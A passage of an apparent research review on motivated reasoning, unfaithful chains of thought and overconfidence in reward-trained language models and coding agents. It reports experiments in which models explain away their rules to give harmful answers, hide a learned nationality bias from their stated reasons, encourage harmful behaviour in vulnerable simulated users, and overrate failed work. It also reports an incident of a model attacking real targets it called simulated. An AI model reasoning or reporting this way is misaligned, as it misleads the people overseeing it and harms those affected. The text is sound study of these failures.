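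Finding the habit in a reward-trained model is therefore little evidence of where it came from. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the pretrained model checks its plans, then train several copies of it with graders that differ only in how many flaws they catch. If the habit comes entirely from human text, all the copies should check about as often as the original. If it comes from reward, the copies should check more often under a strict grader and less often under a lenient one. A model could also inherit the habit and have reward strengthen it, in which case the pretrained model would already check too little and the copy trained with the lenient grader would check even less.

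Rewarding copies of a model for opposite answers can also help show whether reward causes slanted arguments. Programmers often defend their own code, so a model that imitates them might tend to argue that its change didn't cause a problem, regardless of which answer earns reward. The copies would then share that slant, but their arguments should diverge if reward creates it.

Comparing a model before and after RL is difficult in practice. A pretrained model doesn't readily act as an agent, so researchers have to show it examples of the task, which may themselves encourage or discourage checking. Developers also commonly add a stage between pretraining and RL, which Yuan and colleagues describe as fine-tuning on long worked solutions that teach the model to test and verify its own answers. A model that checks its work after RL may have learned to do so during this fine-tuning, so researchers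 should also measure it just before RL. Even the pretrained model may already reflect the effects of reward, since its training text can include the output of earlier models trained with reward.

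## Models that argue for what they were rewarded to do

Howe and Carroll used different rewards to train copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model that anyone can download. They then told each copy to follow written principles that conflicted with its training, and found that the copies increasingly argued for not following the principles.

The experiment used three sets of questions. The first contained 300 harmful requests, such as asking how to rob a bank, and the researchers rewarded answers that complied. In the second, the model had to recommend either a safe option with a middling result or a risky one that could turn out better or worse. The third offered a choice between a payoff now and a larger one later. For each of the last two sets, the researchers trained one copy of the model toward each option, which made five settings in all.

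Each copy went through ten rounds of training. In each round it wrote 16 responses to every question, with a chain of thought before each answer. Another copy of Llama scored responses to harmful requests for compliance on a scale of 1 to 10, and a simple rule scored each recommendation 1 or 0. Training then made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely. The copies usually reached the maximum reward within the ten rounds.

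For the tests, the instructions for each copy of the model included a "constitution", a list of principles opposed to what that copy had learned. For example, a copy trained to prefer immediate payoffs was given principles that favoured long-term benefit. In all five settings, the copies followed the constitutions less as training went on.

The copies tended to reinterpret the principles rather than openly reject them. One copy, told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, chose the immediate payoff. It misread a principle about helpfulness and played down the later gain with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". Another convinced itself that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

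A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the average rating rose steadily during training. One of the two researchers checked these ratings by scoring 50 of the texts by hand. The two sets of scores matched exactly for 27 texts and differed by at most one point for 46. When the researchers grouped the scores into low (1 and 2) and high (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.802 out of a maximum of 1. However, all 50 texts came from a single setting, and the researcher who scored them had helped design the experiment.

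This check shows that Gemini and the researcher used the label in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the label identifies slanted reasoning. Gemini saw the principles alongside the reasoning, so it could usually tell when the reasoning was leading to an answer the principles forbid. A judge that gave a high score to any argument for breaking the principles would also have reported a steady rise.

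### Opposite rewards, opposite arguments

The paired settings are stronger evidence than the ratings. One copy learned to recommend safe options and another learned to recommend risky ones. When Howe and Carroll gave each copy principles that favoured the opposite choice, it still argued for the one its training had rewarded. The copies trained on immediate and delayed payoffs did the same. The copies in each pair started as the same model and practised on the same questions, so differences in knowledge or skill can't explain why they took opposite sides.

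This is close to the swap test, but the researchers changed the principles along with the reward. The copy trained toward safety read principles that favoured risk, and vice versa. A better-controlled version would show both copies the same principles and ask each which option those principles support.

Asking that question would also separate beliefs from preferences. Training can make a model more cautious without distorting its beliefs, but what a list of principles says is largely a factual matter. A copy would be biased if it claimed that the principles support the safe option when they don't. If it instead wrote "the principles favour the risky option, but I recommend the safe one anyway", it would be disobedient but not biased.

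The instructions in the main experiment may have encouraged rationalisation. For the two sets of choices, the model had to say what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles one by one. Howe and Carroll point out that the model had already read the principles when it gave this first view. They also tried simply telling the model to follow the principles rigorously. Compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell during training while motivated reasoning rose, though less smoothly. So the order of the questions seems to have strengthened the effect without being its only cause.

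The experiment has other limits. The researchers used one small model and ran each setting once, so they could not report error bars. They tested about 60 questions per setting, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. Any single figure is therefore unreliable, though a similar trend in all five settings is less likely to be due to chance. All of the training data also conflicted with the later principles. The researchers find it hard to believe that a leading developer would train on such data, and ask what would happen if only 5% of it were problematic.

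The reasoning also sometimes persuaded a weaker reviewing model to accept answers that it had rejected when it saw the answers alone.

### When the rules are part of the model's training

Developers usually train a model to follow rules as well as putting them in its instructions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens when later rewards conflict with rules learned in training. They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), while the Llama model has 8 billion. They trained it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They also trained it to prefer America and certain cheeses, because arbitrary preferences made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

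The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in maths form, and the models with trained-in rules did so for 60%. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same.

After the same rewards, 92% of the harmful answers from models with trained-in rules had a chain of thought arguing that the rules didn't cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. One chain of thought dismissed a shiv as "just a small weapon". Another justified helping someone use stolen credit card details on the grounds that nobody would suffer physical harm. The original model often treated a dangerous request as an ordinary optimisation problem and gave no justification.

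This resembles Kunda's claim that people hold on to a conclusion only if they can justify it to an outsider. A model needs a justification only when a rule forbids its answer, and it must then explain the rule away or admit to breaking it. The researchers also tried three versions of the rules, which gave different reasons for following them or none at all, and the models explained the rules away about equally often in each.

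The gap between 92% and 34% probably overstates the difference in bias. To create examples for the rule training, Khursheed and colleagues gave the original model questions along with the rules and told it to consider the rules while reasoning. The trained models may therefore have learned to discuss their rules at every opportunity. Once training with rewards had led them to answer anyway, any discussion of the rules would usually have to end by setting them aside. It would also be useful to measure how often the models admitted that an answer broke a rule.

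Khursheed and colleagues also describe an experiment by Colognese and Ward (2026) in which models trained to oppose cheating later learned to cheat for reward. These models showed more motivated reasoning and more often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. The two experiments suggest the effect isn't limited to Llama or to principles that first appear in the instructions. But gpt-oss-20b is small by current standards, and Khursheed and colleagues say they can't claim their results extend to much larger models.

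They suggest that such rewards may have contributed to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. An incident alone can't show which part of a model's training caused it.

### Slanted reasoning that reward never reached

The phrase "RL-induced motivated reasoning" comes from an earlier experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some approved when it encouraged them. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave the others appropriate advice.

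The model wrote no chain of thought during this training. Afterwards, the researchers asked it to reason privately before replying, and showed it the same user with two different sets of character traits. When the traits matched those of users who rewarded encouragement, the model defended the harmful advice in its reasoning, almost always by claiming that it was for the user's own good. Sometimes the model misread the user's situation to do this. In the training data, those traits usually suggested that the user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which is a reason to give more careful advice.

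Reward can't have directly shaped the model's private reasoning, because the model wrote none during training. Williams and colleagues speculate that the model had absorbed the justifications it gave to users and then repeated them in that reasoning. They base their account on examples rather than measured rates, and caution that the text may not reflect how the model reached its decisions.

Slanted reasoning may not require reward. Howe and Carroll credit *Thought Crime* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) with first showing that training on harmful examples can distort a model's later reasoning. In that work, models learned to imitate harmful answers that came without reasoning. When the researchers switched reasoning back on, the models rationalised their misbehaviour. One possible explanation for both results is that training changed what the models did more than what they treated as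 acceptable, and the models used reasoning to justify the difference.

### Whether the argument does any work

In the experiments on harmful requests, a reader can often spot the bad argument, but this is harder when each argument seems sensible by itself. In *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, Andy Arditi and others used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to approve or reject applications for a $5,000 loan. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

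After training, the model followed this rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but nationality never appeared as a factor in its reasoning. Its stated reasons were about money, education and employment. Nationality came up in 43.9% of responses, hardly more than before training, and usually only in a summary of the application.

The researchers then gave the model two loan applications that differed only in nationality. Each applicant was a 65-year-old man who wanted to borrow $5,000 and whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called the Canadian's deficit a minor concern and his loan small compared with his income. It treated the American's deficit as a sign of financial strain and his loan as a significant part of his income.

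The reward was also the model's only feedback about which applications deserved approval, so the model may have learned that Canadians are good borrowers instead of learning to favour them. That could explain its decisions, but not why it judged identical finances differently or left nationality out of its reasons.

It is less clear whether these arguments helped the model decide. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, describes one way to test this, which is to cut off a chain of thought after each sentence and make the model answer there. If the remaining text would not have changed the answer, the model probably wrote that text after settling on its conclusion. The text can still be accurate, because someone can decide first and then explain the decision correctly.

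The loan researchers used a different test. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, kept the reasoning, and changed the nationality in the application. If the recommendations depended only on the application, nearly all of them should have flipped. About 85% stayed the same, so the slanted reasoning mostly determined the final answer.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a later post, nevertheless argues that much of this text is left over from earlier in training. When the model happens to approve a Canadian early on, reward reinforces both the decision and whatever reasoning came before it. Later, the network learns to apply the rule without writing anything first. The reasoning then no longer affects the reward, but nothing in training removes it.

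At the request of the post's author, Arditi tested this by making the trained loan model answer immediately.

| Test | Recommendations that followed the nationality rule |
| --- | --- |
| The model reasons first | 99.5% |
| The model must answer at once, though its instructions still ask for reasoning | 73.6% |
| The model must answer at once, and its instructions don't ask for reasoning | 81.3% |

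Guessing would score 50%, so the model kept between 48% and 63% of its advantage over guessing. The post attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is vestigial. That conclusion is too strong, because text that did nothing could not have kept 85% of the recommendations the same when the nationality changed. Both results would make sense if the model could apply the rule directly but usually followed an argument once it had written one.

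One commenter doubted that useless reasoning would survive if developers rewarded only the outcome and penalised long responses. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it.

The post is more convincing about how slanted arguments arise. The loan researchers also tried rewarding approval only for applicants whose expenses exceeded their income. Before training, when the model discussed income, it usually treated a deficit as a reason to reject, but rejecting these applicants now lost reward. The model earned more reward when it called the deficit small or dwelt on the applicant's master's degree, so training reinforced that kind of reasoning. This meets the functional definition of motivated reasoning because the reward determined how the model weighed the same evidence, though the model didn't need to want anything for this to happen.

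The leftover explanation can't fully account for the other experiments. Howe and Carroll introduced their principles only after training, so the models must have constructed arguments about them during the test. The models may still have had a general habit of defending the answer that training favoured. Howe and Carroll also believe their tasks can be answered without a chain of thought, so it is unclear whether the arguments influenced the answers or merely followed them.

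### Looking for the conclusion before the argument

Researchers can also look for a decision inside a language model before the model writes anything. They examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent each position in the text. A probe is a small, separate predictor that infers something about the model from these activations. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the correct label and then test it on new ones.

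In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to study how models respond to hints. They tested three models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) on multiple-choice questions about algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then again with a hint pointing to each option in turn. The hint might be an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the text marking one option as correct.

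The researchers labelled a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted answer, "resistant" if it kept a different answer, and "aligned" if it also chose the hinted answer without the hint. They excluded responses that mentioned the hint. The remaining motivated and aligned responses are hard to tell apart by their text, because both end in the hinted answer without citing the hint.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing gives 50%. For comparison, they gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the question, hint, whole chain of thought and answer, and had it estimate whether the hint had changed the answer.

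| Activations taken | Cases the probe had to separate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the chain of thought | Motivated from all others | AUC of 65–82% |
| Before the chain of thought | Motivated from aligned | About as accurate as GPT-5-nano |
| After the chain of thought | Motivated from aligned | More accurate than GPT-5-nano, by a smaller margin for Llama |

So before a model starts to reason, its activations carry some information about whether it will adopt the hinted answer, but this doesn't show that the model has already decided. A model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to adopt a hint, so a probe could predict adoption fairly well just by detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

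The comparison with GPT-5-nano also gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on labelled examples of the behaviour, while GPT-5-nano worked from a short description of the task. A stronger model might do better with the same text, but no model could detect the hint's influence in a chain of thought that contains no trace of it.

Another test used a probe to identify which option the hint had pointed to. In one example with Qwen, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the chain of thought, close to chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. At the end of the reasoning, probes could usually identify the hinted option in Qwen and Gemma even when the model had rejected it, so a probe's success does not show that the model relied on the hint.

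*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds causal evidence by identifying a direction in a model's activations that predicted its final answer before any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations along that direction, the model changed its answer and sometimes invented facts to support the new one. In other cases, its stated conclusion did not follow from its premises. The experiment shows that imposing a conclusion on a model can lead it to produce reasons to match, but not how often this happens without intervention.

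A model can follow a hint without having a motive to reach the hinted answer. Suppose a model gives option B a 40% chance of being right and option A a 30% chance, and an expert who is right 80% of the time chooses A. If the expert's errors fall equally on the three wrong options, A now has about an 84% chance of being right, so an unbiased reasoner should switch to A. If the model then left the expert out of its explanation, the explanation would be unfaithful, but the reasoning would not be motivated.

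The hint that attributes an earlier answer to the model comes closest to giving the model a motive, since it may defend that answer to stay consistent. This hint also made the model switch answers most often, but the researchers had shown the model the earlier answer and then asked it to explain its reasoning, which the model could have taken as a request to justify that answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin used the models as their developers released them and did not vary the reward in training. Their results therefore can't show whether RL creates or strengthens the pattern.

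An instruction to pursue profit is more like a motive than a hint is, because it changes the model's goal without adding evidence about the case. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) compared how eight models handled safety risks with and without such an instruction. The models acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their chains of thought under both conditions. But with the instruction, the share of chains of thought that used financial arguments for escalating the concern fell from 56.0% to 46.1%, and the share that used them to dismiss it rose from 24.2% to 36.1%.

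The models still recognized the risk, but they more often found financial reasons to accept it. This is not clear evidence of biased belief, because an instruction to value profit can properly change how much weight a model gives to risk. The motive also came from the instructions rather than from training.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Models sometimes rationalise even when nobody has planted a hint or tried to bias them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". The correct answers must be opposite, but the models sometimes answered "yes" to both or "no" to both and gave plausible reasons each time.

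For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and answered no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

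The researchers counted a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean toward "yes" or "no" on similar questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini rationalised on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04% (two pairs). These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may differ.

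Some of the contradictions might come from memory rather than rationalisation. Changing the wording of a question could lead a model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, and then reason honestly from each. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a typical model changed its facts but not its style of argument in about half of the contradictory pairs. Faulty recall can't explain the roughly 18% in which the model used the same facts and changed only the argument, as in the river example. Probing also showed that activations partly encoded the lean toward "yes" or "no" before the reasoning began.

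A tendency to answer "no" is still an odd sort of motive. Reversing the question reverses what "no" implies about the world, so the model can't be favouring one belief about where the river is. It seems to habitually give a certain answer to a certain kind of question and be able to find reasons for it. This is rationalisation as the term is used for people, but it doesn't require a preference about the facts.

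The comparison between models gives little support to the idea that reward training is the main source of rationalisation. Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been pretrained, rationalised on 3.25% of pairs, while Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later chat version, did so on 2.09%. The versions differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test, but it suggests that a model can learn to rationalise from human text.

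Models trained with RL to reason at length generally did better than ordinary chat models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationalisation rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% with it. Part of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. With a short limit on its thinking, it declined at least once on 27% of the questions, citing a lack of information. With a much longer limit, that figure fell to 6.5% and rationalisation became slightly more common, because the model sometimes invented reasons where it had previously declined to answer.

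Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for bad reasoning behind correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It gave the right answer after finding a solution for n = 1 and trying a single example for n = 2. It claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all larger values, but it showed no such examination.

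When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in separate conversations to judge steps like this from their own work, the models classified them as clearly illogical. They could recognise the flaw when asked directly, much as observers thought of obstacles that the student planners had left out.

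## How agents judge their own chances of success

Judging a whole piece of software is harder than judging a single step in a proof, because the judge isn't told where a fault might be. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate a coding agent's chance of success, and all three greatly overestimated it.

The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult programming problems from real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files, and automated tests determine whether it works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a separate copy of the same model acted as a judge, estimating the probability of success. Some judges received only the task and the existing code, some also received the agent's unfinished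 work, and some received the finished patch (the changes the agent made). Judges could read the project's files but not change them.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | After the work, when told to find bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

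Across all models and methods, judges estimated at least a 70% chance of success for 62% of the attempts that failed, but less than a 30% chance for only 11% of those that succeeded. This asymmetry adds little to the averages in the table, because a judge that always answered 75%, without reading anything, would rate every failed attempt above 70% and no successful one below 30%.

The judges' poor ability to tell successes from failures is a more serious problem than their overestimates, because people can correct for estimates that are merely too high. For judges who saw the finished patch, the AUC for this was 58% for GPT, 51% for Gemini and 55% for Claude, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

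### Estimates before and during the work

Judges that had not yet seen a patch did slightly better than those that had, with AUCs of 62%, 53% and 64%. The differences aren't statistically significant. Gemini succeeded only 22 times, for example, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 64% runs from 49% to 78%. But the difference is in the same direction for all three models, which is odd because seeing the patch should help.

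One task asked for a new dark-mode option in the web browser qutebrowser. A judge that saw only the task gave the agent a 45% chance of success. It thought the biggest risk was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, and had no reference to look it up in. Another judge, which saw the finished patch, put the chance at 82% because the logic seemed sound. The patch failed, though not necessarily for the reason the first judge gave. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the judge, which then focuses on how the code looks instead of how hard the task is.

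*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports a more extreme case with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model working in a computer terminal. On one task, the model predicted an 18% chance of success. It then made 32 attempts, and one succeeded. When it reviewed the attempts afterwards, it scored 31 of them as successes.

Estimates made partway through the work followed a different pattern, falling as the attempt progressed. Kaddour and colleagues, who call this "cold feet", had judges estimate each attempt's chance of success when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. From the first check to the last, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The decline was mostly uninformative because estimates fell by similar amounts on attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Claude's fell slightly more on those that succeeded (46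 points against 38). Gemini may be an exception, since its AUC rose from 49% to 64%.

Claude's average estimate rose from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61% for finished patches. If the judges were only biased toward predicting success, their estimates would not be expected to fall so low partway through. It seems more likely that they relied on how the work looked, since finished work tends to look better than unfinished work. The judges of unfinished work were also told to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered their estimates.

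### Telling the judge to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues gave another group of judges the finished patch and, as in a premortem, told them that their job was to find problems with it before estimating its chance of success.

A bug-finding judge did better than an ordinary judge on a patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task was to make a certain identifier appear in search results, and the agent had added it to the list of fields that the program fetches by default. The ordinary judge noted that other identifiers were handled the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding judge followed the data further and found that the function that builds the final output left the new field out, so the program would fetch the identifier and then drop it. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

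On average, the prompt lowered estimates by 12 to 15 points, which brought them closer to the truth. A judge might be detecting more of the faulty patches, in which case its estimates should fall mainly for those. Or it might be lowering every estimate by the same amount. This would also improve calibration, since most attempts failed, but it wouldn't help a user decide which patches to reject.

| Model | Average fall for patches that worked | Average fall for patches that failed | AUC, ordinary judge | AUC, bug-finding judge |
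| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 55% | 64% |

The bug-finding prompt lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount whether or not the patch failed. A simple statistical adjustment of GPT's ordinary estimates left an average gap of 1 percentage point between stated probability and actual success rate, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for patches that failed, which suggests they could detect some failures, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

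If the detection is real, it may have come from extra effort. Bug-finding judges took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for ordinary judges, and cost about twice as much to run. In Byrnes's account of red teams, people keep searching because they want to find a fault, so the longer search could be part of how the prompt works. Researchers could test whether effort explains the result by telling a third group of judges to confirm that the patch works, but making them search for just as long. Even when looking for bugs, a judge can still be overconfident. In another of the paper's examples, the bug-finding judge dismissed its own concerns as minor and gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that failed.

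### Whether the judges had a motive

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes inflated estimates to motivated reasoning, arguing that an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. It cites Kaddour and colleagues' results as consistent with this. But each judge in that experiment was a fresh copy of the model with no memory of writing the patch, so it had not committed to anything.

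A judge might still prefer code that resembles its own. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a sample of 25 by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches.

| Judge | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated its own 19 points lower than GPT's. The researchers conclude that self-preference can't explain the overconfidence, which appeared in all four combinations of judge and patch author. GPT may not even prefer its own patches, since Gemini also rated them higher and GPT did succeed more often over the full 100 tasks (35% against 22%). GPT may have recognised the better work, or both judges may like the way GPT writes code.

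Models that judge a coding agent's patches apparently accept some failed ones even when the agent doesn't argue for them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three other models judged patches with or without the agent's closing message. The message made no significant difference to how often they accepted patches that failed.

So models overrate patches even when they have no work of their own to defend. They could still have a general bias towards approval, learned from reward or from human text. The judge could also make the same mistakes as the agent. If a model misunderstands how a library works, a second copy will probably miss the resulting bug too, with no motive involved. The result doesn't show how the agent that wrote the patch would have judged it, and that agent might have been even more lenient.

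The bug-finding prompt is a rough swap test because it changes the judge's goal but not the patch. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, as one would expect if the judge leans towards whatever conclusion suits its instructions. However, the two groups of judges didn't have quite the same evidence, because the prompt may also have led judges to think that the patch probably contained bugs, and those who searched for longer saw more of the code.

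### Estimates that guide decisions

A model could state a high probability of success without acting as if it were true. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

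The models' decisions were close to rational given their estimates of their chances of success. They generally accepted a contract when their estimate was above some threshold, and they were somewhat averse to risk. But their estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. This is evidence that the overconfidence affects what the models do as well as what they say.

The models also saw the result of every contract they accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate had fallen to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Its estimates of success fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. At the end, all the models still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%. The instructions told them to maximise profit and to treat past failures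 as a sign of overconfidence, so the task gave them an incentive to be accurate. Paying people for accuracy has had similarly modest effects.

Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict, before starting work, whether they could solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the researchers found no such trend among GPT or Llama models.

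Their last experiment followed agents through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. After each command, the agent estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. The researchers told it that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not whether it succeeded. Even so, every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Its confidence rose quickly on tasks it later solved, but also rose slowly on tasks it later failed. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

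Kaddour and colleagues observed the opposite, a drop in confidence. Barkan and colleagues' agents were rating their own unfinished work, whereas Kaddour's judges were reading a record of work by a different copy. The contrast resembles the one between Buehler's optimistic planners and pessimistic observers. Doing the work may make an agent more hopeful about it, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and instructions. A direct test would ask the working agent and a fresh copy the same question at the same point in the work.

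### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still have trouble recognising faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had models accept or reject finished code without knowing who wrote it, and the models were right 53% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient, accepting 77% of the incorrect work and rejecting only 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra was harsh, rejecting 58% of the correct work, but it still accepted 40% of the incorrect work. Astra's result is a counterexample to the idea that models judge code badly because they want it to work.

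Other measurements vary widely with the kind of task. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a coding agent's stated confidence had an AUC of only 57%. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models averaged 72% after completing tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports about 89% for GPT-5.5's beliefs about which terminal tasks were feasible. This shows that poor discrimination isn't universal, although the figure rests on only about 70 tasks, and they came from several tiers of difficulty, which makes them easier to rank.

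In the coding experiment with the AUC of 57%, a method that used a smaller model to analyse the agent's output reached 77%. The output therefore contained signs of likely failure that the agent's stated confidence didn't reflect. An agent would produce this pattern if it avoided thinking about failure, or if it had never learned to turn such signs into a confidence estimate.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points when rebuilding a program from scratch. But agents usually expected tasks to take longer than they did, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy. General optimism doesn't explain both errors, because it would have made the time estimates too short. The agents may have based those estimates on how long people take, since most of their training text describes human work.

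In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often repeating a data analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates clustered between 30 and 70 out of 100 and correlated only moderately with the real frequencies (0.34), even when the data contained a real effect. The estimates were hedged rather than overconfident, but they were still of little use.

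Apparent optimism can come from noise. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that ran their own machine-learning experiments. In a contest to train a model quickly, agents claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them, because random variation between runs was larger than the effect of most changes. Of the 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that wasn't real. An agent that picks out its best results will overstate its improvements through the optimizer's curse alone, unless it allows for the noise.

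### The same model before and after reward training

If reward teaches agents to expect success, a model's estimates of its chances should rise more during RL than its actual success rate does. *Tmax* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with RL on terminal tasks, rewarding only the final outcome, to produce Tmax-9B. Suvarna and colleagues' measurements allow this comparison for the two models, which both estimated their chances from the task description alone.

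| Test set | Model | Actual success | Average estimate | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier tasks | Before RL | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| Easier tasks | After RL | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Harder tasks | Before RL | 22% | 63% | 41 points |
| Harder tasks | After RL | 32% | 56% | 24 points |

RL reduced the model's overconfidence, mainly by raising its success rate, though its estimates also fell a little. This is evidence against the idea that rewarding results inevitably inflates a model's expectations. But the model made these estimates before it started work, so they don't show whether it would defend work it had already done.

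RL training hardly changed the model's ability to recognise successful work. Suvarna and colleagues had the original and RL-trained models each choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each of the easier tasks. Random choices would have picked a successful attempt 42% of the time, and perfect choices 85%. The original model picked a successful attempt 54% of the time and the RL-trained model 55%, even though RL had made the model 13 points better at doing the tasks itself.

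Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, compared another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after RL on household tasks in a text-based game. When the reward covered only success and correct formatting, the average gap between stated and actual success barely changed, from 42 points to 43. This is weak evidence about the reward's effect, though, because the model didn't get better at the tasks either. Rewarding accurate estimates as well reduced the gap considerably.

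Hathidara's untrained model also shows that a model can be overconfident without favouring a conclusion. In a check on 64 tasks, with randomness turned off, it estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% at the first step of every task. It completed only about 20% of tasks overall, so it appears overconfident by 30 points, but giving the same estimate for every task isn't motivated reasoning.

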